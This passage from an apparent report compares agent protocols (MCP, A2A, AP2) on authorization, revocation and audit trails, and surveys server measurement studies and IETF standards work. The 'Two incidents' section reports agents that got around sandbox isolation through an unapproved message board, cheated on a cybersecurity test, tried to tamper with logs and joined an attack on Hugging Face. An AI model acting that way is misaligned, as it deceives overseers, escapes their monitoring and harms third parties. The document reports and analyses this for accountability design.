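5. The credential provider, for example the wallet company, MUST check the payment against the user's limits before it releases a payment token. The hotel MUST check the order in the same way.
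6. The hotel and its payment processor MUST return signed receipts, which contain hashes of the mandates they accepted or refused.

If the user later disputes the charge, the bank can recompute the hashes and check the signatures, which would reveal a changed price or date. The agent, the credential provider, the card network and the payment processor may all hold the payment mandate and its receipt, so the agent's operator can't destroy the evidence by deleting its own copy. This design comes much closer to passing the audit test than anything in MCP or A2A.

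AP2's threat model also suits agents better than the one in RFC 3552, which generally assumes that the computers at each end of a connection are secure. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text from a website or message takes control of an agent. Implementers must therefore treat every agent as a possible attacker. The threat model was written with a hijacked hotel sub-agent in mind.

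### Where AP2's evidence runs out

AP2 describes delegation between shopping agents as possible in principle, but this version does not cover what happens when one agent passes a mandate to another. In the travel example, the user talks to the travel agent, but the hotel sub-agent pays. The sub-agent could draft its own mandates and send them up the chain of agents for the user to sign. That would work, but it would involve the user in the booking again.

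AP2 also doesn't specify how long parties must keep the records or how a bank obtains them. This matters most for the checkout mandate, which only the agent and the hotel are meant to have. If both lost it, the bank could still see from the payment mandate that the user had allowed a payment of a given amount to that hotel, but not which nights the agent had booked. The documentation suggests that an automatic way to request the missing mandate would be a useful later addition.

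In one of AP2's two trust models, the agent's provider runs the trusted surface and signs the mandates for the user. The provider MUST keep the signing key out of the agent's reach. This protects against a hijacked agent, but not against a dishonest or careless provider, which could sign an approval the user never gave. In the other model, an outside party such as the user's bank or wallet vouches for the signature, which makes it better evidence in a dispute with the provider.

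The specification still has problems that a second team of implementers would probably find. AP2 defines the largest allowed payment as a whole number of cents, but its example sets the limit at 100.50. If one company writes €400 as 40000 and another reads the figure as euros, the limit becomes €40,000. The format has also changed quickly. PayPal described three types of mandate, including one for carts and one for intentions, but version 0.2 has two types, each of which can be open or closed. A bank that built audit software for the first design had to rewrite the software.

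### Withdrawing a mandate

AP2's documentation defines no message for revoking a mandate. A mandate may have an expiry time, and AP2 recommends the shortest one that lets the agent finish the task, but the field is optional. The agent SHOULD let the user manage active mandates. This is convenient when the agent works properly, but it makes the user depend on software that may be hijacked. Managing mandates through an outside wallet is out of scope for version 0.2.

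The open mandates in AP2's examples expire one hour after they are created. With the timing from the earlier cancellation example, the window *W* would be 45 minutes, the same as with the one-hour token.

AP2 is better at limiting how much an agent can spend in that time. An open mandate is normally for one purchase, and the agent MUST NOT use it again unless the first attempt was refused. A hijacked agent might ignore this rule, but the credential provider, the network or the payment processor MAY reject the second attempt or invalidate a payment token. For repeated purchases, the user can set a total budget, and whoever checks the mandate MUST add up the earlier payments. An agent with a €400 budget then can't spend more than €400 in total, provided the checker sees every payment. A traveler may value a firm limit on the loss more than a faster cancellation.

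### The hotel booking under all three protocols

None of the three protocols governs how the user tells the travel company's app to book the trip or to drop the hotel. When the travel agent hands over the hotel task, A2A requires an identifier but not a lasting record of the messages. When the sub-agent pays, MCP recommends that it log the call but doesn't require the log to mention the A2A task. Adding AP2 makes a signed record mandatory, as long as the user's approval reaches the agent that pays.

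The travel agent can send the cancellation to the sub-agent through A2A, but the request may fail. Even if it succeeds, no clause requires the sub-agent to inform the payment tool or the authorization server. Under AP2, the wallet company may invalidate a payment token, but someone must first tell it about the cancellation.

In the table, "silent" means the specification has no clause on the point, and RECOMMENDED counts as SHOULD. The A2A column covers the protocol's core operations.

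| What the parties do | MCP, July 2026 | A2A, version 1.0 | AP2, version 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove permission | MAY use authorization; if so, MUST send a token each time | MUST refuse missing or invalid credentials | MUST present a mandate |
| Record what the user approved | Silent | Silent | MUST |
| Share an identifier across records | MAY, with trace numbers | MUST, with task identifiers | MUST, with a hash of the checkout |
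| Record what the agent did | SHOULD, in the client's log | SHOULD, for system errors | MUST, with signed receipts |
| Keep records for a minimum time | Silent | Silent; agents MAY delete them | Silent |
| Limit how long authority lasts | SHOULD use short-lived tokens; MUST refuse expired ones | Silent | SHOULD set the shortest practical expiry |
| Offer a way to cancel | MAY, through an extension for long tasks | MUST, without guaranteed success | SHOULD, within the agent |
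| Make a cancellation reach the payment tool | Silent | Silent | MAY invalidate payment tokens |

### Whether losses produce evidence

All three protocols came from companies, so an industry-led process can produce strong audit rules. AP2 explains that it needs such rules because, without proof of what a user had authorized, banks might hesitate to approve agents' payments and merchants would face too much fraud. PayPal likewise warns of unclear accountability among merchants, card issuers and networks. Any of these companies may have to absorb a disputed €400, and the signed mandates help them establish who should.

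The weaker rules on revocation fit this explanation. Evidence helps each company in a dispute, while prompt cancellation mainly helps the user, who has no direct part in writing the specification. But card issuers also lose money when a hijacked agent keeps spending, so by this explanation they should have wanted revocation too. They may have felt less need for a new mechanism because they can already block a card. Revocation is also harder to specify, since several companies have to act on the same message in time.

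The subject matter may explain as much as the incentives do. Payment companies had decades of experience with disputed charges before agents existed, and knew what evidence they would need. MCP and A2A have to serve weather lookups as well as payments. A fairer comparison would involve other actions where a mistake does serious harm but the user bears it, such as an agent deleting years of family photographs. The AP2 specification says that its system of mandates could apply to actions other than payments, but so far it defines them only for purchases.

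Further work on AP2 is moving to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its standards for signing in without passwords. Two of its technical groups, one on authentication and one on payments, will continue the specification and will have to decide whether to add delegation between agents and a way to withdraw a mandate.

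## Measurements of agent protocols in use

MCP's stricter token rules protect users only on servers that follow them, and AP2's signed approvals help a bank only if companies adopt them. Researchers have scanned thousands of MCP servers to see what operators do in practice. In the largest scan, about 40% of servers let anyone use their tools without credentials. Four months after the July 2026 version of MCP came out, most servers that revealed a version still supported only older ones. The scans show much less about revocation and logs, which outsiders can rarely observe.

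### Servers that ask for no credentials

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 28,715 candidate MCP servers through two search engines that index machines on the internet. They sent MCP's opening handshake to each candidate and got valid replies from 7,973. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools without authentication, 30.45% used OAuth, and 29% used static tokens or API keys.

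Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled at random were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one server, meant for internal use, let anyone query more than 5,000 company records containing customers' names, phone numbers and addresses. A server that doesn't require callers to identify themselves can log little more than their network addresses, so the owner would have had trouble informing customers about who had read their data.

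*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that 91.8% of 414 servers tested in July 2026 lacked OAuth, but this figure overstates how many servers are unprotected. Padilla did not test servers that rejected the scanner's first requests for lack of credentials, so the sample left out many well-protected servers. The paper also calls the servers without OAuth "unauthenticated", although some of them required an API key. Padilla counted the servers that required no credentials at all in only one scan, and found 106 of 464 (23%).

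*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined source code instead of live servers. The official MCP registry, a public directory where anyone can list a server, had 21,643 entries in August 2026. Kraishan's program searched the code of 14,353 of them for risky patterns and flagged 9.57% as open to the network without authentication. A manual check of 42 of these flags confirmed 30, which lowers the estimate to 6.83%. The rate is probably this low partly because many servers in the registry run on the user's own computer.

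For *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) reached 76 servers and found only seven open. Of the 76, 56 were on Smithery, a commercial platform that puts a login in front of the servers it hosts. None of those 56 was open, and 53 required credentials, compared with 10 of the 20 servers hosted elsewhere. Sohail cautions that careful operators may prefer Smithery. Still, the platform's default may have led operators to require credentials when MCP's optional rules did not. The sample is small and its date is doubtful. Sohail gives June 2025, but the earliest record Kraishan found in the same registry is from September of that year.

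| Study | Servers | Where they came from | Open without credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live | Internet search engines | 41% |
| Padilla | 464 live | Eleven public sources | 23% |
| Sohail | 76 live | Official registry and Smithery | 9% |
| Kraishan | 14,353, from their code | Official registry | 7%, after correction |

The range shows how much the result depends on where researchers look. Authentication also keeps out well-meaning inspectors, so Sohail could check only the seven open servers' tools for hidden instructions, and found none.

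### Keys that do not expire

A canceled agent can use a token only until it expires, but a static API key has no expiry date. If the hotel sub-agent holds such a key, it can keep paying until somebody replaces the key or the payment company stops accepting it.

In Zhou and colleagues' scan, almost half of the servers with authentication (2,312 of 4,740) used static tokens or keys. Astrix's *State of MCP Server Security 2025* found that 53% of servers relied on static keys or personal access tokens, which their owners rarely replace, and only 8.5% used OAuth. Astrix, a security company, released a tool for this problem along with the study, so it had an interest in an alarming result. The university researchers' figures are milder but still show heavy reliance on static credentials. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), from another security company, reported that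 several MCP tools, including official servers for GitLab and Google Maps, left API keys where malicious software could find them.

OAuth does not guarantee a short window either. A scan can detect that a server uses OAuth, but not whether its tokens last five minutes or a week. Measuring the window *W* would mean obtaining a token, revoking it, and then using it repeatedly until the server refused it. Zhou and colleagues went through the login process on 119 servers, but their nine types of flaw all concern how a client obtains a token, not how the token expires or is revoked.

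All 119 servers had at least one flaw, and 115 had a weakness in how they let new clients register themselves. Such a weakness can also make an audit trail unreliable, because the client named in a log may not be the one that acted. But the researchers selected servers that allow self-registration and had to leave out 316 that were behind strict company access controls, so the results do not describe OAuth servers in general.

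On 81 of the 119, the MCP server also obtained authorization from an outside service, such as Notion, to act for the user. A user who disconnects an agent from one of these servers may leave the server's access to that service in place.

### How quickly servers adopt a new version

Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that older servers may not have kept up. All four of the main software kits supported the July 2026 version by the end of its first day, according to Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, but server operators have been much slower.

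Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, drew 1,000 remote servers at random from the official registry and contacted them on 24 October and 24 November 2026. They sent each server one request in the new format and one that opened the old handshake, then recorded which requests worked.

| | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| Old versions only | 499 | 400 |
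| Old and new | 98 | 123 |
| New version only | 29 | 26 |
| Demanded credentials | 292 | 275 |
| Unreachable or unclear | 82 | 176 |

Among the servers that revealed a version, the share supporting only old versions fell from 79.7% to 72.9%. Part of this fall occurred because 46 old-version servers on one host stopped answering in November. Without that host, October's share would have been 78.1%. The estimates are less precise than is usual for a sample of 1,000, because servers on the same domain tend to change together. Allowing for this, Wang and colleagues put the November share between 59% and 82%.

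Tracking the same servers over the month gives a better idea of how quickly they adopted the new version. Of 422 old-version servers that were visible both times, 27 (6.4%) added it. However, 17 of these had rejected the new-format request in October for lack of credentials, so they may already have supported the new version. Sixteen of the 17 shared a domain. Among the 386 servers that had not rejected that request, 10 (2.6%) added the new version.

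If 6.4% of the remaining servers added the new version each month, half of them would have it after about ten and a half months. At 2.6%, that would take more than two years. Two observations are too few to tell whether either pace will hold, but a revocation rule added to MCP's next version could plausibly take a year or more to reach most of these servers.

Server operators face little pressure to upgrade quickly, because MCP sets no date for retiring old versions. The makers of popular clients could add pressure by refusing to connect to old servers, much as browser makers refuse certificates that break their rules. But those clients would now lose access to most of the servers in the sample, and Wang and colleagues advise clients that need broad coverage to keep the old handshake. Clients have also been slow to upgrade. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao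 and colleagues, 2025) found that only 95 of 341 clients supported MCP's newer way of connecting to remote servers in August 2025.

Some servers are several versions behind. In November 2026, 523 answered the old handshake, and 120 of them (23%) chose a version from before June 2025, when MCP began to require tokens bound to a particular server. Seventeen chose the first version, which had no authorization rules. The older rules may matter little for these servers, since all of them answered without credentials and some may not use tokens at all. Token rules matter most for the 275 servers that required credentials, but those servers did not show which version they supported.

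### Logs, and tools that change

Outside scans can't measure what share of servers keeps usable logs, because the logs are on the operators' machines. The closest measurements concern how AI agents write software. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (2026) examined 4,550 proposed code changes in 81 open-source projects. In 58.4% of the projects, agents changed logging code less often than human developers did. Developers rarely gave explicit instructions about logging, and when they did, the agents failed to follow them 67% of the time. If developers build MCP servers with these agents and don't check the logging code, the servers may keep poor records, but the study did not test this.

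Scans of the public internet generally miss company servers, which may be better than the ones they find. *Enterprise Identity Integration for AI-Assisted Developer Services* (2026) describes an internal MCP server that uses the employer's login system, which made it easier to trace who had done what. A tool call took 90–120 milliseconds, very little of it spent checking the token. The server validated tokens with the login system's published keys, which proves that a token is genuine but does not by itself show whether it has been revoked.

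A complete log can also be hard to interpret if the tool it names has changed. Kraishan compared successive registry entries for 8,900 servers that had published more than one version. About 41% had changed a description or destination without changing the identifiers, and 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of the moves were routine, but a client can't tell from the registry whether a move was routine or a takeover. The registry also keeps no record of tool definitions, so if a log shows that the hotel sub-agent called `pay` in August, a bank investigating in November can't use the registry to find out how the server described that tool at the time.

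The bank may not even be able to find the server or its operator, and then it can't get the logs it needs to reconstruct a disputed payment. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July 2026, 193 (42%) no longer responded three days later. Some were probably short-lived tests, and others may have moved or been temporarily offline.

Kraishan also looked for servers that pass a caller's token on to another service, which MCP has forbidden since June 2025. When a server does this, the second service's log attributes the server's actions to the caller. The practice seems rare, at about 0.5% of the scanned servers after correction.

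Optional safety information is often missing. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, tried to run 400 randomly chosen servers designed for the user's own machine. Of these, 48.8% completed the handshake and 37.5% never started. Among the tools that the working servers offered, 58.8% lacked annotations about how the tool behaves. The share was 41.5% in a hand-picked set of servers, so studies of well-known servers probably make the ecosystem look better than it is.

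These gaps matter more as agents make more changes to outside systems. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites Stein's analysis of 177,436 tools, in which tools that directly change such systems rose from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026.

### A2A on the public web

Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, looked for A2A agent cards on 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid ones, about one per 116,000 domains. Two people independently judged the text of each card and agreed on 97% of the cards. After discussing the rest, they classified 282 cards as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card tried to get AI models to recommend its own agent above others.

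This count is weak evidence of how many companies use A2A. The search covered registered domains, so it probably missed agents on subdomains and those inside company networks. The researchers also required every field that version 1.0 requires, which may have excluded cards in an older format. The labels describe only the contents of the cards, so researchers would have to send tasks to these agents and cancel some of them to learn how often a cancellation stops the work or how long operators keep task records.

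### Two incidents

Scans show how operators have configured their servers, but not how often people are harmed. One documented case of harm involved Mittwald, a German web host whose MCP server let customers' AI assistants manage their hosting accounts. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026), which draws on the company's report, describes how an attacker exploited a flaw in the server to read the session tokens of customers who had used it, and compromised 56 customer projects.

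To protect these customers, Mittwald had to both fix the flaw and revoke any stolen tokens that had not yet expired. Mittwald believes the attacker used AI tools, but the only evidence it has offered is the timing of log entries.

The second incident shows that a protocol's records cover only the traffic that uses it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how OpenAI agents had coordinated a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents ran in separate sandboxes meant to isolate them, but about 1,200 of them communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not approved. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, they used the board to help one another cheat on a cybersecurity test, and about 700 joined the attack. Their attempts to deceive the test's scoring system included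 trying to tamper with logs.

Even complete MCP and A2A logs might not have contained the messages on that board. The investigators reconstructed what had happened from the agents' transcripts and messages, working at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. An outsider could not have done this without the company's cooperation.

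## How the IETF and W3C took up agent protocols in 2026

METR's investigators could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face only because OpenAI let them read its agents' messages. In 2026, IETF participants proposed standard records that would make outsiders less dependent on such cooperation. Others proposed a protocol that could cancel one part of a task and leave the rest running. Both proposals met objections about their scope. The IETF moved faster on how to find agents, but the charter for that work leaves identity and trust to other groups.

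### From CATALIST to a narrower proposal

A new topic at the IETF often goes through a "birds of a feather" session, or BoF, where participants discuss whether it deserves a working group. Even if they agree that it does, the working group can't form until the steering group approves a charter.

For about a year, people discussed agent protocols in less formal settings. In July 2025, a session that directs new proposals to the right place considered `agent://`, a framework for agents to work together. According to *Outcomes from the joint art and sec dispatch session @ IETF 123*, the session recommended a BoF ("birds of a feather" meeting) that would not try to form a working group. Supporters of other proposals held side meetings in Madrid and Montreal that year.

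The overview session, CATALIST, took place in Shenzhen on 18 March 2026. The Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* (2026) describes the session's purpose as coordinating work inside and outside the IETF and identifying what the IETF could take on. In *AI Protocols*, the slides for the session, Jennings, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026) proposed work on calling services, sessions between agents, human involvement, and tightly limited access tokens. They planned to ask for a working group in July.

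In January, Raggett (2026) described a plan for three documents to a W3C mailing list: a framework, a session protocol, and a protocol for agents to carry out tasks together. The third would have overlapped with much of A2A. By July the plan, now called agentproto, had shrunk to the framework and the session protocol. An early version of IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols*, the request for the July session, left any changes to tokens to the IETF's groups on OAuth and workload identity. The IETF slides listed MCP and A2A as related work that the group could coordinate with but "cannot direct".

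This made conflict with existing projects less likely. It also removed the part of the March plan most relevant to revocation, since a session protocol can deliver a cancellation but can't make a payment tool reject a token.

### Canceling the hotel and keeping the flight

The agentproto BoF met in Vienna on 23 July. The IETF's attendance list for the session has 368 names, about a fifth of the participants in that week's meeting. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) are still a draft. Orie Steele, one of the chairs, compiled them with Anthropic's Claude Code from the note-takers' text, the chat and the slides, and marked the speakers' names as provisional.

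Three of the supporters, from Cisco and Alibaba, gave the example of a business traveler who wants to "cancel the hotel, keep the flight". They argued that existing web protocols handle this badly. HTTP treats each request separately, and WebSocket, which keeps a connection open, can't close one part of a conversation or give an urgent message priority.

They proposed a new layer between MCP or A2A and the transport below. It would keep a tree of sessions, with one branch for the flight and another for the hotel. Closing the hotel branch would leave the flight branch open, and the cancellation could arrive before a large file already in transit. In the earlier formulas for the window *W*, this would shorten *d*, the time a cancellation takes to arrive, but not *L*, the lifetime of a token that a hijacked sub-agent still holds.

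Some of the audience doubted that agents needed the session layer. Maxwell Gerber pointed out that MCP was about to remove its own sessions, which it did five days later. Richard Barnes thought this looked like a problem for applications and asked where else such a layer existed. The protocols for web pages, email and remote logins, among others, have no way to pause and resume. Nottingham asked why a protocol would handle this better than the programs at each end.

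A travel company could track its own bookings without a new protocol. Tracking them is harder when a second company runs the hotel agent and a third runs the payment tool, because all three have to understand a cancellation in the same way. A2A already has a cancellation request, so supporters of a lower layer had to show what it would add beyond a common message.

Santosh Pallagatti raised a related objection, asking why the MCP and A2A communities would rebuild their protocols on something new from the IETF when both already manage sessions and context at scale. Jonathan Rosenberg, one of the original proponents, had argued earlier that MCP's struggle to combine sessions with large numbers of servers was evidence of the need for a new protocol. Developers could also see it as evidence against a new protocol, since MCP's maintainers solved the problem by removing sessions.

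Ted Hardie suggested that the group define how context passes between companies, such as which task a request belongs to, instead of building a session layer. MCP and A2A developers might then see the work as adding to their protocols rather than replacing them. Parisa Foroughi noted that A2A already has a context identifier, and Brian Trammell answered that the IETF could define exactly what such an identifier means, for A2A and others to use. Trammell wanted the group to find the "minimum viable set of primitives", the few basic operations that agents need and older programs did not.

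This smaller version also seems more useful to the bank. If every company's records used the same identifier for the hotel booking, with the same meaning, the bank could match them without waiting for anyone to replace a transport.

### Farrell, Jennings and the missing proof of concept

Stephen Farrell, who had opposed the banks' TLS extension eight years earlier, was worried about authorization. Each company in a chain may add information about what the next one is allowed to do, and nobody had shown that agents could pass this information along safely. He suggested dropping the framework and letting others produce a proof of concept, and then the IETF could fill the gaps.

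Cullen Jennings of Cisco accepted part of this. Jennings said that some uses of agents might have no reasonably secure solution today, and that agents need security well beyond current practice. Jennings saw the IETF's rigor on privacy and security as a reason to do the work there.

Farrell and Jennings agreed that the security problem was unsolved, but disagreed over whether an IETF group should help solve it or wait for a proof of concept. QUIC's history supports Farrell's case for waiting, because the IETF improved a protocol that Google was already running. OAuth's history supports Jennings, because a weakness that spreads before anyone fixes it can last more than a decade. Waiting also creates risk outside the IETF, since companies meanwhile keep connecting agents to payment tools with whatever tokens they have.

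IETF (2026) lists projects from the same meeting's hackathon, including "The payment agent that cannot overspend" and a tamper-evident record of what an agent did. But a hackathon demonstration falls far short of showing that several competing companies can pass authority safely.

Pamela Dingle of Microsoft said that starting a session is easy but revoking it is hard, especially if the agent is no longer available. In the hotel example, a sub-agent that has gone offline can't confirm a cancellation, and a thief may still hold a copy of its token. Notice of the cancellation has to reach the payment tool by a route that doesn't depend on the sub-agent.

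Naveed Ihsanullah asked about a gap in the plans for audit. The draft charter gave auditability and independent revocation as motives, but sessions end and credentials expire. A bank investigating an agent's actions three months later needs to know who was responsible for the agent, a person Ihsanullah called the durable owner. The OAuth and workload groups provide credentials for a running program, but nothing guarantees that these can still be traced to anyone once the program has stopped. This is a practical problem, because 42% of the MCP servers in Padilla's scan had stopped responding within three days. The minutes record no direct answer to his question.

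### What the July counts mean

The chairs ended with a show of hands. The results were not binding, and the chairs planned to confirm them on the mailing list.

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
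| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should the IETF form a working group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Three-quarters of those with an opinion wanted to form a group with this charter, but three-quarters thought its scope was wrong. If the same 210 people answered both questions, at least 68 of them held both views. They may have trusted the group to correct its scope later. Some may have called the scope wrong because they wanted to add something, since Laurent Ciavaglia, who presented part of the proposal, warned against confusing "is it correct" with "is it complete".

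More than three times as many people offered to write or review drafts as offered to implement the result. But the implementation question came up during the session, and only 110 people answered it, compared with 194 for the question about drafts. The count also doesn't show who employs the 42 people who offered to implement the result. One company with as many users as Google had when it brought QUIC to the IETF would matter more than dozens of small ones.

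The presenters give more reason for doubt. The minutes list eight, from Alibaba, China Mobile, Cisco, Huawei and Nokia. Cisco has a seat on A2A's steering committee, but nobody from Anthropic or Google presented. Dapeng Liu of Alibaba did report that someone from MCP had proposed an edit to the charter, and took this as a sign of willingness to cooperate.

The news site Forkast prematurely called agentproto a working group. The same article explained that participants still had to rewrite the charter and send it for review. The minutes don't record that the group was chartered, and they end with plans for a new mailing list and more work on the text. In October, the steering group approved another agent group's charter, which listed AGENTPROTO among the groups to coordinate with. This suggests that the effort was continuing, but doesn't establish that it had a charter of its own.

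### DAWN gets a charter by leaving things out

The October charter belongs to DAWN, which works on how to find agents. DAWN held its BoF two days before agentproto's. IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026) shows an active working group with an approved charter, last updated on 22 October. DAWN therefore went from BoF to charter in about three months.

DAWN's scope had narrowed considerably by the time its charter was approved. In July the name stood for "Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named entities". The IETF slide deck *Discovery of Agents Workloads and named Entities* included finding an agent with particular capabilities, or computing resources in a particular country. Under the approved charter, a client learns only the minimum public facts about an AI resource, such as its type, how to reach it and which protocol it uses. The charter excludes searching the wider internet,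 ranking agents and matching them to a user's request.

An August draft of the charter said the group would "consider" confidentiality and integrity for the information it exchanged. IETF ballot records show that Roman Danyliw, a member of the steering group, blocked the draft and asked whether this wording would let the group ignore them. The approved text says the group "will provide integrity of all the discovery information", which should prevent an attacker from altering an entry to redirect hotel bookings to another address. The charter makes no equally firm promise about confidentiality, and only refers to existing protocols for "any needed" privacy.

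The charter also excludes managing agents' identities and evaluating whether to trust them. A bank could use DAWN's protocol to find out where an agent is today, but not who owned it in August. Charles Eckel, the area director responsible for agentproto, welcomed the exclusions because they kept DAWN focused. They may also explain part of DAWN's speed, since they leave the hardest questions about agents to others.

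### How AUDIT would record the hotel booking

Mirja Kühlewind of Ericsson and Henk Birkholz of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT have proposed an IETF group called AUDIT, short for Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a user who asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that nobody can cancel. Agents from three companies took part in the booking, and the user can't tell which one made the mistake.

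Their design has each participant write its own records. Applied to the hotel booking, with the one-hour token from the earlier example, the records might look like this:

| Time | Type of record | Who writes it | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:04 | Interaction | Travel company's app | The user approves a hotel for at most €400 |
| 10:05 | Delegation | Travel agent | The hotel sub-agent may pay up to €400 until 11:05 |
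| 10:20 | Authorization transition | Travel company's app | The user withdraws permission for the hotel |
| 10:41 | Action | Hotel sub-agent | It pays €400 |
| 10:41 | Service | Payment tool | It accepts €400 from the hotel sub-agent |

Separate records are useful only if someone can connect them, so every request also carries an audit context. The context contains an identifier for the whole trip, another for the event that led to this request, and a list of the parties so far (the user, the travel agent, and the hotel sub-agent). It could be sent in HTTP headers or inside the access token. It resembles the W3C trace numbers that MCP uses, but also records who is acting, for whom, and with what permission.

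The bank starts with the payment tool's record and follows the identifiers back to the user's approval. It finds that the user approved this payment but withdrew the approval 21 minutes before the tool accepted the payment. The bank could also use the records to estimate *W*. If the tool first refused the sub-agent at 11:06, the window was between 21 and 46 minutes long.

The payment tool's record is the most valuable here because the design requires services to record the request as they received it, not as the agent described it. A sub-agent's report of paying €300 would contradict that record.

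Two optional mechanisms make the records harder to fake. One is attestation, in which the machine that produced a record reports what software it is running and how that software is configured, in a form that an outside verifier can check. The verifier compares the report with the values it expects and issues a signed result. If the hotel agent's operator had replaced its recording software with a version that leaves out failed payments, the comparison should reveal the change. But attestation would probably miss prompt injection, because a hijacked agent can still be running the right software.

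The other is a transparency log, which can use the same kind of hash tree as Certificate Transparency. A participant signs a record and submits it. The log returns a receipt, which proves that the record existed in that form when the log accepted it. The hotel agent's operator could delete its own copy but could no longer deny the record or present a different version. The receipt doesn't cover earlier changes, so an operator that waits a day before submitting a record can edit it during that time. Under the draft, consequential records should go to the log before they leave the operator's systems, or as soon as the network permits.

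An Audit Store holds the records for anyone with permission to examine them. Kühlewind and Birkholz want it to be separate from the agent, because an agent's records about itself can't settle a dispute. They also allow a less demanding arrangement, in which each agent has its own store and sends copies of its records to the store of the agent it deals with. The travel company would then hold the hotel agent's records too, which protects against deletion but not against false records.

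### Missing records and revealing ones

The draft acknowledges that it doesn't solve three problems: a service that refuses to record what happened, operators that all collude, and an AI model with bad aims. Refusal is probably the most common danger, since it takes only one company that doesn't want to pay for record-keeping. Certificate Transparency had the same problem until Chrome began to reject unlogged certificates. Banks could similarly refuse payments that arrive without an audit context, but the draft leaves real-time enforcement out of scope.

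That limit also applies to revocation. The system records that the user withdrew permission at 10:20, but doesn't send the payment tool an instruction to stop. Altanai Bisht had wanted agentproto to provide audit signals so that applications could detect misuse, and these records might later serve that purpose.

Good records also reveal a lot about the user. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that the identifier for the trip lets companies connect a person's activity across services, and that the list of parties exposes who took part earlier. The payment company might learn which travel agency the user chose, which it doesn't need to know to charge €400. Even a log that contains only hashes shows that something happened at a certain time.

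They suggest that companies could keep conversations in their own systems and log only hashes, encrypt identifiers so that only an auditor can read them, or use a different identifier with each service. They also suggest replacing the list of parties with an opaque number at the boundary between two organizations. Each of these protections makes the bank's work harder, because someone has to keep the key or the list that connects the numbers and agree to hand it over. If the hotel agent's operator keeps it, the bank again depends on the company with the most reason to withhold it.

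### AUDIT's two attempts

Kühlewind and Birkholz announced the proposal in May 2026 and asked several existing groups for comments. Their proposed charter called for an architecture, a common format for records, extensions to protocols such as HTTP and OAuth, and advice on deployment. It excluded audit policies and compliance rules.

One early objection was that the IETF already had groups for much of the proposed work. Fossati (2026), in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, saw "quite a lot of overlap" with the groups on OAuth and workload identity, among others. The proposal does borrow heavily from them, and the formal request, Kühlewind (2026), *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, listed only one entirely new piece, the data model for records. That is a reason to doubt that AUDIT needs its own group, but the bank needs the whole chain,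 and the existing groups have no obligation to make their pieces fit together.

Sweeney (2026), an engineer at cred.ninja, asked how a delegation chain would work when one party uses an API key or a cookie instead of OAuth. Zhou and colleagues found static tokens or keys on 29% of the MCP servers they scanned, so this would happen often. If the hotel sub-agent pays with a key it uses for all its customers, the key doesn't show whose trip the payment is for. An HTTP header could carry that information, but another party could change the header unless somebody signed it.

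On 6 July, the IETF declined the request for a July session, and the history in IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026) gives no reason. Kühlewind and Birkholz published a new version of the architecture in September, and AUDIT got a place at the November meeting in San Francisco.

The IETF agenda for that session allotted 90 minutes, including 30 for open discussion of the scope and charter, and barred presentations of proposed solutions. Kühlewind's overview included privacy, and three speakers were to present uses of audit by consumers, by companies that rent cloud computers, and for conversations in audio and text. The agenda ended with questions to the room but doesn't record the answers. As in July, even if the answer was favorable, the steering group would still have had to decide on the charter.

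### Where agents get their identity and authority

Most of these proposals rely on other groups for identity, mainly WIMSE, which works on identities for workloads (running programs). In March, about 100 people at a side meeting in Shenzhen discussed how far existing methods would cover agents. Liu's *Minutes for IETF 125 AI Agent Security Side Meeting* (2026) record agreement that agents need individual identities and that the IETF should reuse OAuth and WIMSE where it can.

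The participants disagreed over whether an agent is more like a program or a human user. The hotel sub-agent would prove little more than which company it belongs to if it were treated as a program, but as a user it might have its own permissions and an account that an administrator could suspend. Liu thought agents were special programs because they keep information between calls and work on ambiguous tasks. Another participant thought the answer might depend on how the agent is used.

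In August, Eckel reported that WIMSE was in the process of adopting a draft on agent identity and authorization. The draft refers to OAuth for the mechanics of delegation. WIMSE's July session had also included a talk on PEDIGREE, a design for delegation at each step of a chain.

*Cross-Org Agent Delegation*, an August 2026 draft by an individual contributor, proposes that each step in a delegation chain should only be able to narrow the authority it passes on. A travel agent with permission to spend €900 could pass on €400, but the hotel sub-agent could not raise that to €500. With ordinary bearer tokens, the payment tool often has to trust the company that issued the token to have enforced this rule. The draft aims to let any recipient check compliance from the authority it receives.

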